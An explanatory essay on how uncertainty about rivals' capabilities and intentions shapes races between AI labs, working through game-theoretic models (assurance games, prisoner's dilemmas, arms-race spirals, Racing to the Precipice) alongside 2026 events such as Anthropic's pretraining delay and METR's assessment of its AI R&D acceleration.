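# How uncertainty about rivals affects races between AI labs

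## What AI labs can and cannot know about one another

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop the most capable AI models. These AI labs compete for customers, investors and researchers, and each decides how fast to move based partly on what it believes about the others. A lab has more reason to hurry and skimp on safety testing if it thinks a rival is close behind than if it thinks it is far ahead. Labs keep much of their progress secret, so these beliefs are often guesses. Researchers disagree about whether this uncertainty makes the competition more dangerous or whether the labs would behave the same way with full information.

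Anthropic faced a decision of this kind in the autumn of 2026, when it was planning to begin pretraining its next model in November. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI companies need to slow down enough to build the technology safely, and he announced that the company would wait. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the delay was to last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its safety work by January. Amodei estimates that one American lab's lead over another is rarely more than a few months, so six weeks is a large part of it.

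Anthropic had to decide whether to delay without knowing how close its rivals were. OpenAI might have been three months behind, or already ahead with a model that nobody outside the company had seen. Anthropic also didn't know whether OpenAI would respond to a delay by pausing too or by speeding up. OpenAI had made a similar choice in September, when it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

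Pacing means holding development to a speed that safety work can match. Racing means developing at full speed, with less safety work than the lab would choose if no rival were close. A lab that would move just as fast without competitors is therefore not racing.

### Five things a lab may be unsure of

A lab in Anthropic's place may be unsure where its rival stands, what the rival intends, what it is doing now, what it believes about the lab, and how dangerous the technology is.

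A lab's position is how far its capabilities, including those of its unreleased models, are ahead of or behind a rival's. A lab can underestimate a rival that sells a mediocre product but has something much better in-house, or overestimate one that boasts but has very little.

A rival's intentions concern what it would do if the lab slowed down. Labs make promises about this. In 2018 OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites the pledge as a step that a company can take against a harmful race. A rival reading the pledge eight years later has to decide how far to rely on it.

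A lab's current actions are a separate question from its intentions, because it can intend to slow down and not do it, or slow down without anyone noticing. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic's delay. Outsiders never saw the schedule that Anthropic says it changed, they will not be able to tell when the training run begins, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The blogger believes something changed, because Anthropic also disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, but outsiders still have only Anthropic's word for the dates.

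A lab that paces may gain little if its rival thinks it is racing and races in response, so each lab also has to guess what the other believes about it. Common knowledge solves this problem, because everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave common knowledge as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories, who include Amodei, wrote that every company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Everyone in the industry now knows that many of its senior people share this worry, but it is less clear what their employers would do about it.

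A lab's position, plans, actions and opinions are private information, known to the lab but not to its rivals. The danger of the technology is different because no lab knows how likely an advanced system is to escape human control, or how much another month of safety work would help, though a lab may hold test results that bear on these questions. Amodei argues that the danger is also not fixed, because it depends on how carefully developers build the technology.

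Formal models of AI races usually include only some of the uncertainties that labs face. According to Askell and colleagues, Armstrong and colleagues (2016) vary what labs know about their own and one another's capabilities. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states rather than labs, and makes it uncertain whether and when anyone can build superintelligence and which state is more capable of building it. Information may make a race safer in one model and more dangerous in another, and both results may be right because they concern different information. Much of the apparent conflict in this literature comes from this difference.

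### What rivals can see

Much of a lab's work is visible to its rivals. They can buy access to its released models, run them on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and compare the scores. Prices give a rough indication of what a model costs to run, though a lab may sell at a loss. Papers describe the methods a lab has chosen to share. Large data centres can't be hidden during construction, so rivals can get some idea of how much compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models) a lab will have later. Job advertisements and the moves of well-known researchers suggest where a lab is putting its effort.

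Some of this evidence is getting harder to use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. If specialists struggle to measure them in models that anyone can use, a rival lab will have similar trouble with its own tests.

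### What stays hidden

Unreleased models are the most obvious gap in what AI labs know about one another. METR got a rare look at some of them between August and October 2026, when Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training three models since July that were still unreleased when METR published its findings. Anthropic had put its rate of improvement at 1.7 times its earlier rate, while METR estimated 1.9 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to the unreleased models.

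That difference is small, and METR's 95 percent confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, includes the lower figure. But the difference matters to the debate over the pace of AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included.

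The gap between what a lab has and what its rivals can see may widen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and participants also named factors that work against secrecy: revenue from selling the models, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting. One participant described a lab that keeps its strongest model internal and sells cheaper ones derived from it. A rival that tested the cheaper models would then underestimate the lab.

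Labs also guard their training methods. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters and plans to move more research into secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He called the information commercially sensitive and said that releasing it might give others a roadmap for going faster. Outsiders cannot tell whether commercial sensitivity or concern about speeding up other developers weighed more in the decision.

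Even a lab's own staff find it hard to judge how much of its research is automated. METR attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's speed-up to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty. Employees in informal polls said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. A rival trying to predict where Anthropic will be in six months therefore has to guess at something Anthropic itself knows only roughly.

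Labs also cannot see one another's internal safety results. Anthropic wrote public and private versions of its August 2026 risk report, and METR read both. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A competitor relying on the public version would have thought Anthropic was moving more slowly than it was.

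Some of the test results that a lab would like to see from its rivals may not exist. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says it is unclear whether labs test their internal systems as thoroughly as the ones they sell. Labs can't get this information from regulators either, because regulators have no independent way to determine which internal systems exist or what they can do, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

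### When beliefs about a rival matter

This secrecy changes a lab's behaviour only if the lab would have acted differently had it known the missing facts. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, offers a simple way to work out when that is the case. Suppose two labs each choose between pacing and racing, and neither sees the other's choice. As an illustration, let each lab get a payoff of 4 if both pace and 2 if both race, while a lab that paces when its rival races gets 0. We still have to specify the payoff for a lab that races while its rival paces.

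In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, a lab that races alone gets a payoff of 3. This is less than it gets from mutual pacing, perhaps because a hurried system may go wrong and hurt the lab that built it. In each cell below, lab A's payoff comes first.

| Assurance game | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone pays 5. The prize for getting ahead is worth more than anything the labs can have together.

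| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. If neither lab chooses at random, the assurance game has two equilibria, one in which both labs pace and one in which both race. Either can last, because a lab that switches to racing while the other paces lowers its payoff from 4 to 3, and a lab that switches to pacing while the other races lowers its payoff from 2 to 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual racing is an equilibrium, because a lab that abandons mutual pacing raises its payoff from 4 to 5.

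Let *p* be the probability lab A assigns to B pacing. Askell and colleagues give the general rule that A should pace if *p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* is greater than *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*, where *a* is the payoff from mutual pacing, *b* from pacing alone, *c* from racing alone and *d* from mutual racing. In the assurance game, the expected payoff is 4*p* from pacing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2 from racing. Pacing is better when 4*p* > *p* + 2, which means *p* must be above two-thirds, and A is indifferent when *p* is exactly two-thirds.

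In the prisoner's dilemma, if *p* is the probability that the rival paces, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. Pacing would be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible for a probability, so a lab races even when it is certain that its rival will pace.

Beliefs about the rival's choice therefore matter only in the assurance game. If two labs both prefer mutual pacing but each is only 60 percent sure that the other will pace, their confidence falls below the threshold, so both race and each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4. This is an avoidable race, meaning one that the labs would not run if each knew the others' true positions and intentions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the labs would race whatever they learned about each other's choices. Stopping them would require changing the payoffs, for instance by penalizing unsafe development through regulation or liability.

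The two-thirds threshold depends on the payoffs chosen. If the payoff for pacing alone is 1 instead of 0, the threshold falls to one-half. This is one way a lab's position matters, since a lab with a comfortable lead loses less by pacing while its rival races. Askell and colleagues also observe that when one company visibly loses confidence in another, it gives the other a reason to lose confidence in return.

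Beliefs about danger, however, can change which game a lab thinks it is in. Suppose a lab values racing alone at 5 but comes to think doing so carries a 40 percent chance of a disaster that would leave it with nothing. Its expected payoff from racing alone falls to 3, and if the rest of the table stays the same, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

Researchers disagree about which game the labs are in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between rival economies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side's payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's, so slowing down always lowers a side's payoff, whatever its opponent does. This result depends on leaving the risk of losing control of AI out of the payoff, which the paper justifies by calling strategic defeat an immediate risk and loss of control a more distant one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*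 recounts that Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, include that risk and arrive at a trust dilemma.

Labs may face a prisoner's dilemma in some decisions and a stag hunt in others. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theoretic scenarios, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Labs also compete again with every generation of models, and Askell and colleagues note that the prospect of retaliation can give a repeated prisoner's dilemma payoffs more like those of a stag hunt.

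These differences have led to four views of uncertainty between labs. The first is that labs misjudge each other's positions and intentions, and so enter races they would have avoided had they known the truth. The second is that labs take greater risks when they know how close they are to each other, so some ignorance keeps them careful. The third, the full-information view, is that secrecy matters little because labs would race whatever they knew. Finally, some researchers focus more on conduct than on positions, and argue that labs can pace themselves if each can see soon enough whether the other has slowed down.

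## The case that misjudgement causes avoidable races

Some heads of AI labs say they would rather go slower. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke together at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. Hassabis expected human-level AI in five to ten years, while Amodei thought it might take only one or two. According to the Forum's transcript, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the change right, but that this "would require some coordination". Amodei said he wished they had Hassabis's five to ten years.

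At another Davos appearance, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, to give regulation and society time to adjust, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He replied, "I think so," and added that he had always dreamed of the developers collaborating scientifically as the decisive moment approached. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange.

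Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer to slow down but none would do it alone. Taken at face value, their remarks fit an assurance game better. In a prisoner's dilemma a lab keeps racing even after its rival has stopped, whereas Hassabis said he would favour stopping if the others would stop too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, also conclude from the remarks that the labs want a slower pace only on condition that their competitors join in. (They and Transformer credit Amodei with saying that a slower pace "would be better for the world". The Forum's transcript and another in the newsletter A Letter a Day both give the line to Hassabis.)

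Amodei also said Anthropic could not simply slow down, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, he said, the only competition left would be between himself and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

Two labs with these preferences could still end up racing. One might think the other is about to overtake it when the other is a year behind. Or each might think the other would never slow down, when both are waiting for a sign that slowing down is safe. People who hold this view think that such mistakes are common and that better information would prevent many of the resulting races.

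### Misjudging a rival's position

Suppose a leading lab is close to finishing a powerful system and has one rival some way behind. The leader could spend six more months on a safety step that would cut its system's risk of causing a disaster from 20 percent to 5 percent. The follower works at a fixed pace, and its system would carry a 5 percent risk. Only the system that arrives first can cause a disaster. Finishing first is worth 100, finishing second is worth 20, and a disaster leaves both labs with nothing.

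If the follower is more than six months behind, the leader can take the step and still finish first. If the gap is shorter, the step costs it first place. These are the leader's expected payoffs:

| | Gap over six months | Gap under six months |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader takes the safety step** | 0.95 × 100 = 95 | 0.95 × 20 = 19 |
| **Leader rushes** | 0.80 × 100 = 80 | 0.80 × 100 = 80 |

A leader that knew the gap would take the step when the gap was long and rush when it was short. But the leader can't see the follower's unreleased models, so it has to guess. Let *q* be the probability it gives to a short gap. The step is worth 95(1 − *q*) + 19*q*, or 95 − 76*q*, and rushing is worth 80. The leader takes the step only if *q* is at most 0.197, so a one-in-five chance that the follower is close is enough to make it skip the safety work.

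At *q* = 0.3 the leader's expected payoff is 72.2 from taking the step and 80 from rushing, so it always rushes and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If the leader learned the true gap before deciding, it would take the step whenever the gap was long, which happens 70 percent of the time, and the risk in those cases would be 5 percent. It would still rush in the other 30 percent of cases, so the average risk would fall to 9.5 percent. Both labs would benefit. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 80 to 90.5, and the follower's would rise from 16 to 18.1 because a disaster would be less likely to wipe out its second place.

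A leader that puts *q* at 0.3 may be right about the odds but not know which case it is in. It could also be wrong about the odds, as American officials were when they feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union around 1960. If short gaps really occur only 10 percent of the time, a leader that learned this would value the step at 87.4 and always take it. The risk would fall from 20 percent to 5 percent without anyone revealing the follower's position.

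Revealing the gap helps only if the leader was worried enough to rush. At *q* = 0.15, for instance, the leader takes the step without any new information. The example also fixes the follower's pace, so it leaves out how the follower might respond to learning how far behind it was.

The value of second place also matters a great deal. If finishing second is worth 60 instead of 20, the leader takes the step as long as *q* is no higher than about 0.39, so at 0.3 it would no longer rush. Askell and colleagues point out that being first is not always an advantage in business, since a later entrant can learn from the front-runner's research and face less uncertainty about the market and regulation. A lab that overestimates the value of coming first may therefore rush needlessly, even if it knows exactly where its rival is. They also note that in a race with no finish line, a front-runner has less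 reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is. But a large lead can only have this effect if the lab knows it is ahead by that much.

### Misjudging a rival's intentions

A lab can know exactly how long its lead is and still be wrong about whether its rival would slow down. In the previous section's assurance game, a lab needed to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would slow down before doing so itself was the better choice. That threshold depends on the payoffs, so some labs need more reassurance than others.

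In a simple example, labs from a large pool meet in pairs. Ten percent of them race whatever they expect their rival to do. The rest would pace if they were confident enough that their rival would too, and the confidence they need varies from lab to lab, spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent. No lab can tell which kind of rival it has met, but they all know these proportions.

A lab that faces an unknown rival starts with a 10 percent chance that the rival always races, so it is 90 percent confident that the rival will pace. The 18 percent of labs that need more confidence than that will race too, which brings the racing share to 28 percent. Every lab can work this out, so confidence drops to 72 percent and more of the labs that were willing to pace decide to race. The racing share is now 60 percent and confidence is down to 40 percent, which is less than even the most trusting lab requires,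 so every lab races.

All of these steps are reasoning that a lab could do in an afternoon, before anyone has done anything provocative. If two labs are drawn at random from the pool, there is an 81 percent chance that neither is the kind that always races. About four out of five of these races are therefore avoidable, since both labs would have been happy to pace together had each known what the other was like.

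Reducing the number of labs that always race helps little. If only 1 percent of labs always race, the share that races still rises from 1 percent to 3, 7, 15, 30, 60 and finally 100 percent. The argument takes six steps instead of three, and about 98 percent of the races are now avoidable.

Removing the most nervous labs does help. Suppose that 10 percent of labs still always race, but the others need only between 20 and 80 percent confidence that a rival will hold back. Since 90 percent of labs are holding back, all of the others have enough confidence to do the same, and the racing share stays at 10 percent. The nervous labs mattered because they raced in response to the few that always race, which then led labs that would rather not race to join in.

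### How a small doubt can make an arms race certain

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved a general version of this result. Their paper is about governments and weapons and builds on an older idea called the spiral model. In that model, a country buys weapons to defend itself. Its neighbour can't be sure they are only for defence, so it buys some too, which makes the first country more afraid. Both end up poorer and no safer. Baliga and Sjöström mention the rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War, which historians often explain in this way, and the arms race between India and Pakistan.

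The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the spiral model its best-known form in the 1970s. As Baliga and Sjöström recount, he described it as a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. He thought countries fell into the spiral partly because their leaders were irrational and did not understand what was happening. But if everyone knows that the game is a stag hunt, it is hard to see why sensible leaders couldn't agree not to arm. Andrew Kydd added uncertainty in 1997 by assuming that some states are greedy and want war while others only want security. With just two kinds of state, though, security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough.

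Baliga and Sjöström showed how rational governments could race over a tiny doubt. In their model two players decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. Each gets one of these payoffs:

| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **Player builds** | −*c* | *μ* − *c* |
| **Player does not build** | −*d* | 0 |

Here *c* is the player's cost of building, including any moral or political cost, *d* is the harm of being the only one without the weapons, and *μ* is the gain from being the only one with them. For an AI lab, building would correspond to racing, and *c* would include the extra danger the lab brings on itself by hurrying. Because *d* is larger than any possible *c*, a player that is sure its rival will build also builds. Each player knows its own cost but not its rival's, and the two costs are independent.

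A player whose cost of building weapons is below *μ*, the gain from being ahead, builds them regardless of what it expects its rival to do. Such players are rare if *μ* is small. All the others are in an assurance game.

Whether the fear spreads depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. It requires that *F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the probability that a player's cost is *c* or less. Suppose a player with cost *c* expects every player with a lower cost to build. The chance of facing one of them is *F*(*c*), so staying unarmed brings an expected loss of *F*(*c*) × *d*. If this loss is at least as large as the cost of building, the player builds too, since building also gives it some chance of gaining *μ*. When the condition holds for every cost, the same reasoning applies to each player in turn, and the fear spreads to all of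 them.

Their first theorem states that if the condition holds and *μ* is above zero, the game has a single equilibrium, in which every player builds. This is true however small *μ* is and however rare the truly aggressive players are, even though everyone would prefer that nobody build. If the condition fails and *μ* is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some players hold back.

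The condition holds whenever costs are spread evenly from zero upwards, as they roughly are in the example where labs need between 50 and 100 percent confidence. It fails in the example where labs need between 20 and 80 percent, because a gap separates the labs that always race from the most nervous of the rest. It also fails if players know one another's costs fairly well. So the condition can hold even when the chance of meeting an aggressive rival is tiny, but only if players are very unsure how nervous the others are.

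That may be a fair description of AI labs, which know little about how much danger their rivals think they are in. But labs face partly the same danger, so their costs probably rise and fall together, and the model assumes that they don't. Baliga and Sjöström cite later work by other economists suggesting that the result still holds if players' costs differ enough apart from the shared part. Players in the model also choose only once, whereas labs interact repeatedly, and a lab that expects its sprint to prompt the others to sprint too has a reason to hold back.

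In the model, the spiral needs distrust on both sides and can't start if one player's preferences are common knowledge. This is encouraging, because only one lab would have to disclose its preferences. If it could prove that it wasn't the kind that always races, it would reassure its rival and, knowing that it had, could safely choose not to race.

### Whether talking helps

Two nervous labs could talk to each other. Economists call this cheap talk when messages cost nothing to send and bind nobody. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that cheap talk is particularly difficult in a stag hunt, because every player wants its rival to disarm, regardless of its own plans. Peaceful and aggressive players would both say they are peaceful, so nobody would learn anything.

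Baliga and Sjöström found that an arms race can be avoided if each player announces "Dove" or "Hawk" before deciding whether to arm. The race is still certain if the tougher players say Hawk and the gentler ones say Dove. But there is an equilibrium that can prevent it, in which the toughest and gentlest players both say Dove and those in between say Hawk.

The players in between are tough but not aggressive. They would hold back if they were sure that their rival would, and they most want to avoid guessing wrong. Saying Hawk lets them be certain of what their rival will do. If both players say Hawk, each has revealed that it is willing to hold back, and neither builds. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both build. If both say Dove, the gentle players hold back and the toughest ones build.

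The gentle players say Dove because saying Hawk would drag them into more arms races. The toughest players also say Dove because they want their rival unarmed when they build. The in-between players identify themselves by saying Hawk, which leaves a gap between the few very tough players who say Dove and the many gentle ones. That gap stops the fear from spreading, just as it does among the labs that need only 20 to 80 percent confidence. If aggressive players are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from one to nearly zero, and every kind of player is better off.

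Some gentle players will get hurt because they meet a very tough player who says Dove and builds anyway. Baliga and Sjöström show that this is unavoidable in any cheap-talk equilibrium where an arms race is less than certain. Their historical example is Hitler, who in 1935 accepted a naval accord limiting the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one but did not intend to respect the treaties he signed. Britain's offer of a "naval holiday" for 1913 looks to them like a sincere Dove that met a German Hawk, and an arms race followed. They think the test ban treaty of 1963 may have been sincere on both sides.

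Talk isn't guaranteed to work even between sincere players. The same game also has an equilibrium in which players hold back only about half the time, and another in which they ignore each other's messages.

The remarks at Davos look like Dove messages. A lab leader who sincerely wanted to pace would make them, but so would one who planned to race and hoped the others wouldn't race. In this model, it can still make sense for a listener to trust the message if few leaders are dishonest.

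Talk about intentions would help the lab in the six-month example much less, because that lab is worried about how close the follower is, and it can't learn that from a friendly message. Baliga and Sjöström make a similar point about an older model by Thomas Schelling, in which countries attack because of false alarms. They write that cheap talk cannot solve the problem if the cause is a faulty warning system.

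### How talk of a race can start one

Words may frighten a rival as well as calm one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. One danger they consider is that developers will cut corners. They accept that the race language partly reflects real events, such as companies competing for a small number of talented researchers and China announcing ambitious national goals.

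The pool of labs that need between 20 and 80 percent confidence shows how language alone could cause a race. If those labs expect only the 10 percent of determined racers to race, no others will. But if speeches and newspaper articles convince them that half of all labs will race, their confidence that a rival will pace falls to 50 percent. That is too low for half of the labs that were willing to pace, so the racing share becomes 55 percent. Labs that work this out lose more confidence, and the share climbs until everyone is racing. The tipping point is an expected racing share of 40 percent, below which the fear dies away. No lab's preferences have changed in either case, but once everyone is racing, the speeches will seem to have been right.

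Askell and colleagues similarly warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling and can add to the problem the researchers are trying to solve, although their own analysis makes this assumption. They recommend four strategies, one of which is to correct harmful misconceptions about AI development.

The most discussed race is between the United States and China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, reports that large technology companies promote this race in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the prospect of Chinese dominance to argue against safety regulation. People who talk up a race may therefore do so for reasons that have little to do with what they know about the rival.

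In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that the United States may be misjudging China, which in their view does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. Rendall et al. add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about which is ahead.

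If they are right, some of the pressure on American labs comes from a mistake, since Amodei gave foreign competition as the reason his company could not slow down. But he said only that adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. A country could do that without trying to reach superintelligence, and a lab could still fear falling behind it.

### What has to be true for the view to hold

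Misjudgement can cause an avoidable race only if the labs are in an assurance game. According to Fudenberg and Koh, a firm wants to stop as long as its rival stops too if the risk of disaster is high compared with the extra profit from pushing further. If the risk is low, it keeps going whatever its rival does. Baliga and Sjöström likewise concentrate on cases where *μ*, the gain from being the only one with new weapons, is small. They say that a large advantage from moving first makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely, and that talking doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma. A lab that was alone at the frontier of AI might gain a great deal. Askell and colleagues think five things make cooperation easier. One of them, trust, is a matter of belief, and the other four concern what labs stand to gain or lose.

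The Davos statements are weaker evidence on this point than they seem. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to slow down, but it would keep racing even if its rival slowed. Hassabis came closest to saying what his lab would do in that case, but Chang asked whether he would advocate a general pause, not whether his lab would keep to one if it could get ahead by breaking it. The head of a lab also doesn't decide alone, and investors, owners and staff may want something else. Baliga and Sjöström concede this weakness in their own model, which treats each nation as a single person with a single set of preferences.

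The labs must also be wrong about each other, or at least unsure. If a leader rightly fears that its follower is close behind, learning the truth will not slow the leader down. That is why the risk in the six-month example falls only to 9.5 percent, not 5 percent, when the leader learns the gap.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race, by contrast, each player correctly expects its rival to build. Neither knows the other's reason for building, which is usually fear. In such a race between AI labs, an analyst who checked only whether the labs had predicted each other's behaviour correctly would find that they had, and might conclude that the race was unavoidable.

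Removing uncertainty about rivals might not help prevent a race. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjostrom consider a small country that refuses inspections, so that a larger one cannot tell whether it has weapons of mass destruction. The doubt partly substitutes for real weapons, so the small country has less reason to build any. A lab might likewise feel less need to hurry if its rivals already suspected it of having a powerful system in-house, and allowing inspections would remove that reassurance.

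## The case that knowing rivals' positions makes a race more dangerous

A leader that is uncertain about its rivals may still take a safety step if it thinks a close follower is unlikely. In the six-month example, the leader skips the step to protect its first place when it puts the chance of a close follower, *q*, at 0.3. At *q* = 0.15, it values the step at 83.6 and rushing at 80, so it takes the step and the risk of disaster is 5 percent instead of 20.

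Suppose this calmer leader learns the true gap before it decides. In 85 percent of cases the follower is far behind, so the leader still takes the step and the risk stays at 5 percent. In the other 15 percent the follower is close, so the leader rushes and the risk rises to 20 percent. The average risk therefore rises from 5 percent to 7.25 percent.

The leader still wants the information, because its expected payoff rises from 83.6 to 92.75 when it no longer gives up first place by accident. The follower's expected payoff falls from 30.4 to 18.55, so the follower loses more than the leader gains. At *q* = 0.3, by contrast, both labs gained from disclosure.

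What disclosure does to the risk depends on what the leader believed beforehand and on what it finds out:

| | Follower is far behind | Follower is close |
|---|---|---|
| **Calm leader (*q* = 0.15)** | 5% before, 5% after | 5% before, 20% after |
| **Worried leader (*q* = 0.3)** | 20% before, 5% after | 20% before, 20% after |

In this example, learning the gap can lower the risk by more than it can raise it. If the leader is only just calm enough to take the step, learning the gap raises the average risk from 5 percent to about 8 percent. If the leader is only just worried enough to rush, learning the gap lowers the average risk from 20 percent to about 8 percent. Other payoffs would change this balance, and a follower that could react to the news might too.

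### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

The best-known model of an AI race lets every competitor respond. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in a journal in 2016, describes several teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.

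The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner can cause a disaster, however reckless the losing teams are.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high even if the teams don't hate each other, since a lab that expects to earn nothing from second place would have the same payoffs as a team with an enmity of 1.

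Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety, so capability mostly decides the race when *μ* is large. When *μ* is small, a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium for three states of knowledge.

**No team knows any team's capability, including its own.** All *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. In 2013 the three researchers thought this case was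 close to reality, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

**Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk. They win only if every other team is weaker still, so their lack of precautions seldom leads to disaster.

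When everyone knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level is *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead in capability over the second team. The leader's own capability no longer matters except through that lead.

Suppose the model has two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2. If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose full safety and there is no risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability, and the average risk is 33 percent. If both capabilities are public, the average risk is 42 percent.

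### How a narrow lead pushes the leader to cut safety

Suppose the two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0. When each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the follower 0.5. The leader wins with a score of 0.6 to the follower's 0.5, and its safety level leaves a 40 percent risk of disaster.

Once both capabilities are public, the follower can see that a slightly lower safety level would have won. If it chooses a level just under 0.4, it scores just over 0.6 and has nearly a 40 percent chance of success instead of certain defeat. The leader has to cut its own safety in response, which gives the follower a reason to cut again.

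This stops when the leader reaches a safety level of 0.2. Its score is then 1.0, which the follower could match only by taking no precautions, and that would make disaster certain. The leader wins, but with an 80 percent risk of disaster, twice as high as when the capabilities were secret.

Lower enmity would stop the process sooner. At an enmity of 0.5, the follower gets half the value of the leader's success, so it gives up once the leader's safety level falls to 0.4.

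Disclosure has the opposite effect when the leader is far ahead. If the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.6, a leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.9, which leaves a 10 percent risk. A leader that knows both can choose full safety, which eliminates the risk, because it will still score 0.8 and the follower can't score more than 0.6.

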